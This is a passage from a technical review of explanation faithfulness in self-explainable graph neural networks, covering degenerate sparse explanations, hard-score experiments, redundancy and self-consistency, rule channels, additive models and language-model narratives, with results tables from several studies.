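| RBGV | DIR, keeping 1% | 98% | 70% | Green and violet nodes |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 99% | 87% | Green and violet nodes |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 95% | 2% | The digit |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 87% | 99.5% | Background |
| Mutagenicity | GSAT | 81% | 65% | Single atoms |
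| Mutagenicity | SMGNN | 78% | 75% | Single atoms |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84% | 0% | The whole graph |
| SST2P | DIR, keeping 10% | 83% | 50% | Punctuation and common words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83% | 4% | Emotional words |

The last column describes the examples in the paper, so it doesn't apply to every explanation. DIR is missing on MNISTsp and Mutagenicity because it was too inaccurate there to be worth explaining.

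DIR's result on RBGV is the clearest example of how forced sparsity can mislead. Cutting the share of the graph it keeps from 50% to 1% lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 98.0%. In a graph of 100 nodes, 1% is a single node, and one node can't show which colour is in the majority. The extractor must therefore have used the rest of the graph and passed the answer on through its selection, so the high accuracy doesn't mean that the network needs only 1% of the graph.

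SMGNN's result on MNISTsp looks even worse. Its accuracy was 87%, but almost every explanation was rejected, and its scores picked out the digit less well than a random ranking would (an area under the curve of 0.43 against 0.50). The explanations are clearly unfaithful, but it's less certain that the background carried the signal. SMGNN's scores sometimes fell close to zero for every node on this dataset, and the researchers then stretched them to run from 0 to 1 before applying a threshold. The marked background regions may therefore have had only slightly higher scores than the digit. Since a classifier can learn to amplify weak inputs, information about the digit may still have reached it.

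EST rejected none of GSAT's explanations on SST2P because they marked the entire sentence, as they had on SST2. GSAT did much better on MNISTsp, where it found the digit, kept high accuracy and had few explanations rejected. EST also rejected few of SMGNN's explanations on SST2P, although each word's features in SST2 already contain information about the rest of the sentence.

In one of GSAT's runs on RBGV, the network marked roughly one red node in each negative graph and one blue node in each positive graph. These trivial explanations show the right colours but leave out the count. EST rejected 59% of the explanations in that run, while the fidelity minus metric rejected only 1%.

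The 65% and 75% rejection rates for Mutagenicity may include some false alarms, because deleting half of a molecule's atoms leaves fragments that are not molecules, and the check for false alarms covered only RBGV and MNISTsp. Even so, single carbon or hydrogen atoms are doubtful explanations of mutagenicity.

### How much of this is due to sparsity?

For MNISTsp and Mutagenicity, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues made SMGNN's size penalty a hundred times stronger than in their standard training, and EST rejected most of the model's explanations. For SST2P they left the penalty unchanged, and EST rejected only 4%. This fits the idea that strong pressure for sparsity causes degenerate explanations, but the datasets differ in many other ways. The paper gives no EST results for SMGNN on MNISTsp or Mutagenicity with the weaker penalty, so there is no direct comparison.

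With the same standard settings on every dataset, GSAT had rejection rates ranging from 0% on SST2P to 65% on Mutagenicity. Explanations can therefore fail the test even without extra pressure for sparsity. Training may reach a better solution even when a degenerate one is available, but the user cannot control which one it reaches.

Pushing a network too hard to give short explanations can also reduce its accuracy. When its explanations were limited to a small share of nodes, DIR's accuracy on Mutagenicity was only 54%, compared with 76% in standard training. Users who see accuracy fall at least know that something is wrong, but DIR's failure on RBGV came without such a drop.

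Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues report another loss of accuracy on a version of AIDS, a dataset of molecules. Their self-explainable network struggled under strong regularisation, although a simple linear classifier could solve the task mainly by counting atoms. This is only indirect evidence about short explanations, because the researchers increased weight decay, which penalises large weights in the network rather than large subgraphs.

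### Forcing exact zeros

Self-explainable networks can be unfaithful even when the extractor doesn't signal anything, because soft scores let information through from the unmarked part of the graph. An edge with a score of 0.1 still passes on a tenth of its message. Azzolin and colleagues explain that information also gets through because some classifiers start from the extractor's internal representations, in which each node already contains information from its neighbours, or combine the representations of all nodes at the end, including the unmarked ones.

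Forcing every score to be exactly 0 or 1 should prevent failures that depend on soft scores. Azzolin and colleagues tried this on two self-explainable GNNs, GSAT and RAGE. The table gives accuracy and the combined faithfulness score, both out of 100, before and after the change.

| Dataset | GSAT: accuracy | GSAT: faithfulness | RAGE: accuracy | RAGE: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaMS | 100 → 98 | 35 → 21 | 96 → 97 | 33 → 46 |
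| Motif2 | 92 → 53 | 61 → 24 | 83 → 85 | 64 → 65 |
| Motif-Size | 90 → 54 | 60 → 22 | 74 → 78 | 63 → 65 |
| BBBP | 79 → 71 | 27 → 31 | 82 → 84 | 33 → 46 |

RAGE kept its accuracy on all four datasets and became clearly more faithful on two of them. Its gains of one or two points on Motif2 and Motif-Size are smaller than the variation between runs.

GSAT lost almost half its accuracy on Motif2 and Motif-Size. Its accuracy on the training data also fell to around 50%, so the network failed to learn the task. Azzolin and colleagues point out that exact zeros are hard to handle in gradient-based training. An edge with a score of zero sends no message, so the gradient gives little indication of whether including the edge would help.

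Using exact zeros in GSAT doesn't always cause this collapse. In the same paper's experiments on shifted data, exact zeros raised GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 75% to 86%, although faithfulness fell from 58 to 42. The effect on accuracy evidently depends on how the network is set up and trained.

A less drastic change had more consistent results. Azzolin and colleagues made 15 comparisons on datasets where they expected subgraph explanations to be useful. When the final step combined only the marked nodes, or gave unmarked nodes less weight, faithfulness improved in ten of these comparisons and stayed the same in four.

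None of these changes can rule out degenerate explanations. Theorem 1 already assumes hard scores, and the network that selects the violet node gives every other node a score of zero. Azzolin and colleagues recognise the underlying problem, which is that a change elsewhere in the graph can make the extractor select a different explanation, even if the classifier receives only the explanation. They suggest making the extractor more stable under irrelevant changes, but in the red-and-blue example, the changes that alter its selection are relevant and the explanation omits them.

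### Explanations no better than random subgraphs

Earlier work had found that built-in explanations are not reliably faithful. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested GISST and two prototype-based methods, ProtGNN and PIGNN, in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* The prototype-based methods classify a graph by its similarity to prototypes, which are learned examples or parts of examples. Their explanations mark the parts of the graph that best match the prototypes.

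The baseline was random subgraphs of the same size as the explanations. The table gives some of the results, with fidelity based on whether the network's label is correct. BA-2Motifs is a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on whether a graph contains a house or a five-node cycle. PIGNN+P and PIGNN+T are two versions of PIGNN.

| Network and dataset | Fidelity minus (low is good) | Random subgraph | Fidelity plus (high is good) | Random subgraph |
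|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISST, BBBP | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| GISST, MUTAG | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| PIGNN+P, BA-2Motifs | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| PIGNN+T, BA-2Motifs | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

PIGNN+P classified every BA-2Motifs graph correctly, but deleting its explanations made a difference in only 1% of cases, compared with 50% for random subgraphs. PIGNN+T was almost as accurate on the same data, and its explanations were much more sufficient than random ones. The two versions build on different prototype networks, and PIGNN+T encourages its prototypes to be distinct.

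This contrast has more to do with architecture than with sparsity. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be faithful to the prototypes but lose that faithfulness when it is translated, usually inexactly, into nodes and edges. Changing the explanation's length wouldn't fix the translation.

The results for GISST, which does penalise size, are less clear. Its explanations were worse than random subgraphs on BBBP and better on MUTAG, but these results are averages of only five runs, which varied widely. Its fidelity minus on BBBP, for example, was 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Christiansen and colleagues call the study preliminary. They also describe the networks as better at necessary explanations than at sufficient ones, but by their own definitions the scores indicate the opposite.

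### Redundancy under weak pressure

Reducing the pressure for sparsity doesn't solve the problem, according to Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*. They studied why the same network, retrained from a different random starting point, often gives different explanations. They identify the root cause as redundancy, which means that explanations include more than they need to when the constraint on size is weak.

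If the penalty allows 20 edges and the label depends on five, the network can mark 15 others. These have little effect on its loss, so which ones it marks can depend on chance. Two training runs might both mark the five important edges but have none of the others in common, and a reader who sees only one explanation can't tell which edges are important.

Tai and colleagues find redundancy hard to eliminate, but they reduce its effects by combining explanations from an ensemble of networks. If the scores are averaged over five networks, for example, an edge that gets 0.9 every time stays at 0.9, while one that gets 0.9 once and 0.1 four times falls to 0.26. The averaged explanation is more stable, but it describes what the networks have in common and may not be faithful to any one of them, because averaging hides an unusual edge that only one of the five relies on.

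These findings are compatible with the evidence on degenerate explanations. When the pressure to be short is weak, explanations include irrelevant edges along with the relevant ones, as in GSAT's whole-sentence explanations on SST2P. Strong pressure can remove the relevant nodes altogether, and EST detects only this second failure.

### Feeding an explanation back into the network

A network can also be self-inconsistent, meaning that when it is run on its own explanation of a graph, it gives a different explanation. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) find that, on benchmarks with known answers, the two explanations differ mainly on edges outside the correct answer. This suggests a link between self-inconsistency and redundancy.

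As a remedy, they first train the network normally, then freeze the part that computes node representations and fine-tune the rest with a penalty on the difference between the two explanations. This makes explanations more stable across training runs and closer to those that people marked as correct.

Tai and colleagues argue that faithfulness implies self-consistency, but neither one guarantees the other. Suppose a network labels TNT mutagenic and marks two of its three NO₂ groups, then marks only one when it receives just those two. The label stays the same, so the explanation is faithful by their definition, but it isn't self-consistent. The green node in RBGV is a degenerate explanation, yet it is perfectly self-consistent, because when the network receives only that node, there is no blue majority and it selects green again.

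Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the cause of this inconsistency in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. The extractor scores an edge using the representations of its two nodes, which depend on messages from their neighbours. Lowering the weights of neighbouring edges changes those messages, which can change the score even of an edge marked as important. They hypothesise that some edges have a stable positive or negative signal of their own, while the scores of the others depend mostly on their surroundings.

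They use this instability to correct explanations without further training. If $m$ is an edge's score in the first explanation and $\Delta$ is the change in the second, the corrected score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\Delta)\,m\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.9 to 0.4 gets a corrected score of 0.45, while one that stays at 0.8 keeps its score and moves ahead. The method needs one extra run of the network and adds about 4–6% to the computation in practice. It can't correct the green node, whose score doesn't change.

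Tai, Liu and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on sparsity, because they varied the size penalty while keeping the network and dataset fixed. They trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs and measured how closely changes in an edge's score followed changes in the scores around it. With a weak penalty, the scores of edges in the house or cycle were largely stable. As the penalty grew, these scores depended more on the surrounding scores, and at the highest setting they could depend on them even more than the scores of irrelevant edges did. Accuracy stayed at 95–97% under the weaker penalties, then fell to about 93% at a penalty coefficient of 0.5 and to 81% at 1.

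This result comes from one network on one synthetic dataset, and the researchers did not apply EST. But a house or a cycle has only five nodes, so a short and faithful explanation should be available for this task, yet enough pressure for sparsity still made the relevant edges less stable and the predictions worse.

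## Can an explanation be short without leaving out what the network uses?

An explanation can be short and still account for every node if it is a rule, such as the earlier majority rule, instead of a list of nodes. Researchers have also shortened explanations by describing a whole class of predictions at once, by grouping nodes into larger units, and by building networks whose output is a sum of readable parts. These approaches leave out different details, and some are much easier to check against the network than others.

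### A rule channel beside a subgraph channel

The two-channel network from Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, the Dual-Channel GNN, has a subgraph channel for motifs and a rule channel for properties such as counts. The subgraph channel is a self-explainable GNN such as GSAT or SMGNN. The rule channel ignores the edges, adds up the features of all nodes and applies a linear classifier to the totals. A small neural network, the gate, combines the two outputs:

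$$g(G) = \mathrm{gate}\Big(s(G),\ \sigma\big(W \textstyle\sum_u x_u\big)\Big)$$

Here $s(G)$ is the output of the subgraph channel, $x_u$ is the feature list of node $u$, and $W$ contains the learned weights. The function $\sigma$ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1.

In RedBlueNodes, a graph is positive if it has at least as many red nodes as blue ones. If a red node has the features (1, 0) and a blue node has (0, 1), the totals for the earlier graph with 40 red and 60 blue nodes are (40, 60). Multiplying these totals by weights of 1 and −1 and adding the results gives −20, so the label is negative. This rule leaves nothing out even though it doesn't identify any particular node, because nodes of the same color all have the same effect.

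The two channels first train separately for 20 passes through the data, then the whole network trains together. A penalty on large weights keeps irrelevant features out of the rule. Training also gradually pushes the channels' outputs towards 0 or 1, so the gate receives something close to a yes or a no.

Sharpening the outputs affects whether the rule matches what the network uses. In TopoFeature, a graph is positive if it has a cycle and at least two red nodes. A network with a similar gate but no sharpening still reached 95% accuracy, but the threshold in its rule channel averaged 0.17 red nodes. The gate could use the rule channel's degree of confidence, so the threshold no longer described the rule the network used. With sharpening, the threshold averaged 1.23, which means at least two red nodes because node counts are whole numbers.

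Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues state this rule without the tiny weight on uncoloured nodes. Omitting it is harmless in the two training runs whose weights they print, since even 248 uncoloured nodes would raise the threshold only to about 1.7.

### Which channel the network used

The table gives accuracy in percent. To remove a channel, the researchers set its output to zero.

| Dataset | Subgraph network | Alone | With rule channel | Channel used | Subgraph channel removed | Rule channel removed |
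|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | GSAT | 99 | 100 | Rule | 100 | 50 |
| RedBlueNodes | SMGNN | 99 | 100 | Rule | 99 | 50 |
| TopoFeature | GSAT | 99 | 100 | Both | 50 | 60 |
| TopoFeature | SMGNN | 95 | 100 | Both | 50 | 50 |
| GOODMotif | GSAT | 93 | 93 | Subgraph | 34 | 93 |
| GOODMotif | SMGNN | 93 | 93 | Subgraph | 34 | 93 |

In GOODMotif, the label depends on whether a graph contains a house, a five-node cycle or a crane shape, so a subgraph is the natural explanation. On all three datasets, the network used the channel or channels that suited the task. Removing a channel it used cut accuracy to roughly chance, while removing an unused one made almost no difference.

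The drop to 50% on RedBlueNodes means that the gate had learned to give the subgraph channel almost no importance (2% to 5%). The rule is therefore practically the network's own computation, and a reader doesn't have to trust a second method to describe it. The drop doesn't mean that the subgraph channel couldn't learn the task, because GSAT and SMGNN each reach 99% without any rule.

On five real datasets, adding the rule channel changed performance by no more than two points. The networks used the subgraph channel for MUTAG, BBBP and the handwritten digits. For SST2, the two-channel versions of GSAT and SMGNN used only the rule and reached 87% accuracy, compared with 86% without the rule channel. Adding up the word features therefore works as well as selecting part of the sentence, which fits the earlier finding that GSAT gave every edge in SST2 nearly the same score. But this rule isn't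 easy to interpret, because its weights apply to individual numbers in the language model's word embeddings, which mean little to a person.

A similar problem arose with the AIDS molecules, where the linear classifier gave noticeable weight to several features. To get a simpler rule, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues gave every atom an extra feature with the value 1, so that summing it over a molecule gives the number of atoms, and they penalised the weights more heavily. For the two-channel SMGNN, they report a rule that sets a limit of about 13.9 atoms, averaged over nine training runs.

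In eight of those runs, the limit is between 12 and 15. In the ninth it is 22.2, but this figure leaves out three atom types whose weights are nearly as large as the weight on the atom count. Including those weights lowers the limit to between 11 and 14 for a molecule made of these atoms. Although the network computed a simple sum, the stated rule was wrong for that run because it omitted these terms.

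### Accuracy on different graphs

A network that has learned the right rule should also work on graphs unlike those in its training data. For RedBlueNodes and TopoFeature, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues tested the networks on larger graphs, with up to 250 nodes, and on graphs generated by a different random process. For GOODMotif, they changed the graphs that the motifs are attached to. The table gives accuracy in percent.

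| Dataset and change | GSAT | GSAT with rule channel | SMGNN | SMGNN with rule channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes, larger | 98 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| RedBlueNodes, other process | 98 | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| TopoFeature, larger | 81 | 87 | 55 | 93 |
| TopoFeature, other process | 87 | 86 | 75 | 98 |
| GOODMotif, first change | 67 | 72 | 65 | 82 |
| GOODMotif, second change | 57 | 49 | 62 | 43 |

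The rule channel helped SMGNN most on TopoFeature. GSAT's gains on that dataset are uncertain because its two-channel accuracy varied by 12 or 13 points between runs.

The results for GOODMotif are harder to explain. The rule channel had almost no importance on the original data, yet adding it raised SMGNN's accuracy by 17 points after one change to the data and lowered it by 19 after the other. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues attribute the drop to the general instability of networks that haven't been trained for such changes. But the variation between runs was only four to six points, so chance is unlikely to account for the drop. A channel that looks unused on the original data may still affect training or become active when the data changes.

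### Faithfulness of the remaining subgraph

When the rule channel handles the count, the subgraph has less to explain, so it should also be more faithful. Without the rule channel, SMGNN marked the cycle in TopoFeature but not the red nodes, although the label depends on both. With the rule channel added, its subgraphs were more compact and concentrated on the cycle.

To measure the change, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues shuffled the explanation scores at random and divided the faithfulness of the shuffled explanation by that of the original. A ratio of 1 means the original is no more faithful than the shuffled one, and a ratio near 0 means it is much more faithful.

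| Network | TopoFeature | GOODMotif |
|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| GSAT with rule channel | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| SMGNN | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| SMGNN with rule channel | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Only SMGNN on TopoFeature improved clearly. The average for GSAT combines very different results at different deletion budgets. When the test deleted 1% of the graph, the ratio rose from 0.50 to 1.00, perhaps because deleting so little rarely changes the label. At 5% it fell from 0.27 to 0.05, and at 10% from 0.48 to 0.12.

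SMGNN's ratio of 1.00 on GOODMotif is more worrying because it means the explanations were no more faithful than shuffled ones, even though the network used only its subgraph channel on this motif task. A rule channel can handle counting, but it doesn't fix an extractor that fails to identify the relevant subgraph.

### Rules for a whole class

The two-channel network has to be trained from scratch, but other researchers derive rules from an existing network. GraphTrail (2024) builds logical formulas from motifs to match the network's predictions. A formula for mutagenic molecules might be "contains NO₂ or contains a certain ring". According to Armgaan and colleagues, some of whom also developed GraphTrail, the method handles only graphs whose nodes have discrete labels, such as atom types. In a citation network, hardly any two neighbourhoods have the same shape and the same words, so there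 may be no repeated motif to use.

Armgaan and colleagues' newer method, GNNXEMPLAR, looks for similar nodes instead of identical subgraphs:

1. It compares the network's internal representations of nodes with the same predicted label and finds the nearest neighbours of each.
2. It picks a small number of representative nodes, or exemplars, that are among the nearest neighbours of as many other nodes as possible.
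3. For each exemplar, a language model receives summaries of nodes that the exemplar represents and of nodes that it doesn't. The summaries contain features, the predicted labels of nearby nodes, and average differences in features.
4. The language model writes a short computer program that should return "true" for the represented nodes and "false" for the others.
5. The method runs the program, sends the mistakes back to the language model and asks for a better version, until the program is accurate enough or reaches a limit on attempts.
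6. The language model translates the program into ordinary language.

A node fits the class if it meets the rule of at least one exemplar. The method compresses thousands of predictions into a few rules, but these rules leave out details of individual predictions. For example, a rule can require that most of a paper's neighbours have the label "Neural Networks" without showing which citations were decisive.

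To test faithfulness, Armgaan and colleagues measured how often the rules agreed with the network on new nodes. Agreement ranged from 78% on WikiCS to 93% on BAShapes. On Cora it was 83%, so the rules and the network disagreed on about one node in six. Three earlier methods for explaining whole classes scored between 22% and 56% where they produced a usable result.

Checking whether a rule agrees with the network on existing nodes is a weaker test than changing the graph, because a rule can match the network's labels without using the same information. GNNXEMPLAR's rules could have this problem. They may refer to the labels that the network predicted for a node's neighbours, but the network computes with the neighbours' features and doesn't receive those labels as input.

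The length of such rules is also a choice, like the size of a subgraph. *LogicXGNN* (2025) records which of a set of yes-or-no properties each training graph has, then fits a decision tree to these records to get compact rules. The tree's depth limits how complex the rules can be. Since *LogicXGNN* collects these properties only from graphs the network classified correctly, the rules may not describe how the network makes mistakes.

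### Explanations at several levels

In some graphs, groups of nodes form natural units, such as the ring and the NO₂ group in nitrobenzene. *Stratified GNN Explanations through Sufficient Expansion* (Ji, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses such units to explain a prediction at more than one level. Its method, STFExplainer, treats each group as a single node and scores each connection between groups using the network's representations of the atoms inside them.

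The network can't take a graph of groups as input, so STFExplainer expands the selected groups into all their original nodes and edges. For nitrobenzene, "ring connected to NO₂" expands to nine atoms and nine bonds. The method then runs the network on this subgraph and adjusts the scores to bring the prediction closer to the original one.

The reader sees two groups instead of nine atoms, but can't tell whether the network used all nine. The groups come from chemical knowledge or the design of the dataset, not from the network, so the explanation would show a whole group even if the network used only one oxygen atom in it.

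On the Mutagenicity molecules, subgraphs from STFExplainer preserved the label in 95.1% of cases on average. The best alternatives reached 94.3%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. On synthetic graphs whose label depends on whether houses or wheels are more common at the corners of a square, STFExplainer recovered 67% of the correct edges, and the next best method recovered 56%. Every method kept the label on all of these graphs, so the methods didn't differ in fidelity.

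Ji and colleagues also measured how many of the original edges the explanations need. For a set of crystal structures called metal–organic frameworks, STFExplainer had to keep about 59% of the edges on average to reproduce the prediction to within 5%. An explanation can therefore consist of a few groups and still include most of the graph. This is a fair way to summarise a network that uses many atoms, as long as the reader can see what each group contains.

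### Networks that add up separate effects

Additive models avoid the problem of approximation by making the whole network simple enough to display. The Graph Neural Additive Network (GNAN), from Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, learns one curve $f_k$ for each feature and one curve $\rho$ for distance. Node $i$ gets the following value for feature $k$:

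$$h_{ik} = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\ \rho\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right) f_k(x_{jk})$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_i(d_{ij})$ is the number of nodes at that distance from $i$. The model adds these values over all features, and also over all nodes when it labels the whole graph.

The Mutagenicity molecules contain 14 atom types, so the complete model consists of 14 numbers, a distance curve and a constant. Anyone can recalculate a prediction from a single figure showing these. The explanation covers every atom at every distance and is exactly faithful, because it is the model. But it doesn't help someone who needs to understand a different network already in use.

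Information that an additive model leaves out can't affect its predictions. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) shows that GNAN can't distinguish certain graphs because it represents structure only through distances. The paper compares two six-node graphs in which every node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance two, but only one of the graphs contains triangles. If the node features are the same, GNAN must give both graphs the same score.

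They also object that GNAN's node scores are blurred. Suppose node $u$ has a feature effect of 1 and its neighbour $v$ has none, and the distance weight is 1 for a node itself and 0.5 for a neighbour. If the total of 1.5 is split by which node receives each effect, $u$ scores 1 and $v$ scores 0.5, although $v$ contributed nothing. But Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' printed formula for node importance groups the effects by the node they come from, so $u$ scores 1.5 and $v$ scores 0. The objection therefore applies to the first way of splitting the total, not to the model.

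AMIGA, a model by Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, adds three effects for each node: one for its features, one for the motifs it belongs to, and one for the combination of the two. It finds the motifs by looking for small patterns that are more common in the training graphs than in randomly rewired versions of them. In one molecule, the features contribute −0.70, the motifs 0.12 and the combinations −2.25. With a constant of 0.67, these add up to the model's score of −2.16. Three bromine atoms in a particular motif account for most of this score, each adding −0.64 through the combination effect.

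Those three totals are short and account for the whole score, but they don't show which atoms were responsible. Showing that takes a row for every atom, so the explanation gets longer as the molecule gets larger. The contributions also don't predict the effect of deleting an atom, because a deletion changes which motifs the remaining atoms belong to. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues warn against treating the contributions as causal effects.

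The paper doesn't test faithfulness separately, since the parts add up to the output by design. It tests plausibility on two synthetic datasets with known answers, where AMIGA's node scores picked out the correct nodes almost perfectly (areas under the curve of 0.99 and 1.00). Making the model readable lowers its accuracy. The table compares areas under the curve for predictions.

| Dataset | GNAN | AMIGA | Best ordinary GNN |
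|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| NCI1 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| PROTEINS | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| PTC-MR | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues had found a smaller drop in performance. In their tests, GNAN was best or second best on nine of 13 tasks, and its accuracy on Mutagenicity was within a point of the best network. The two papers use different measures and test set-ups, so the size of the drop evidently depends on more than the dataset. If a simple model matches a complicated one on a task, there is little reason to use the complicated one and explain it afterwards.

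### Fluent text that may be wrong

People often prefer text to a drawing of a subgraph, but a convincing text may not be faithful to the network. Cedro and Martens use a language model to turn GNNExplainer's scores into narratives. The scores show that a feature mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the prediction. To write a coherent story of cause and effect, the language model has to supply the direction itself, and it can get the direction wrong.

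One narrative explaining why a network predicted a rating of 7.96 for the film *8½* suggests that the film's low box-office revenue may go with high artistic value. It could just as easily have treated high revenue as a sign of popularity. The narrative adds that the director, Federico Fellini, is renowned, but Cedro and Martens don't list reputation among the kinds of information in the dataset. The narrative in their basketball example presents a player's connections as support for the prediction of a high salary, but the first connection it discusses is to a player with a low salary.

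The best reply to this objection is to test the text's content against the network before anyone reads it. In Baghershahi and colleagues' study of text graphs, the language model selects nodes, so researchers can run the network on those nodes. GNNXEMPLAR goes further by requiring a program, whose output can be checked against the network's. When Armgaan and colleagues asked for a rule in one attempt, without rounds of correction, agreement with the network fell on every dataset and varied more between runs.

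They also report a case in which the tested rule was implausible but described the network correctly. On a question-and-answer website, inactive users are mostly connected to active ones, but the rule described inactive users as tending to be connected to each other. The researchers checked the network's predictions and found that it had labelled the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too. A language model that relied on common sense might have written the expected pattern and hidden this error.

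This is one example, and the agreement scores are for the program, while the reader sees a text translation that could drop a condition or change a threshold. To check the translation, researchers could have someone write a new program from the text alone, then compare both programs with the network on the same nodes.
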